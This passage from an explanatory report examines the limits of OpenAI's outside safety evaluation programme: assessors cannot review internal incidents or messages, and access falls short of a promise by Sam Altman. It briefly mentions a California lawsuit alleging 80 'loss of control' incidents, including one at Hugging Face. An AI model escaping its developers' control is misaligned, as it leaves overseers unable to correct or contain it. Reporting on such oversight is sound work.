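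A second objection, which thezvi raises in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, but the agreed work does not include that. Incident records would be particularly useful because the number of incidents is in dispute. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). No court has yet tested that figure, and it may depend on what the state counts as an incident.

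The terms also fall short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who on 12 September matched Anthropic's pledge to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. In that case competition raised a safety standard, a possibility that Barkett and colleagues' test leaves out. Two months later the assessors had no access to the company's internal messages and could speak only to some of its staff. thezvi notes that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's promise. The programme is a success by the accord's standard, and its retreat from the promise may be temporary, since OpenAI describes it as a first phase and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. Reviewers of the next phase will need to compare it with the September promise as well as with the first phase.
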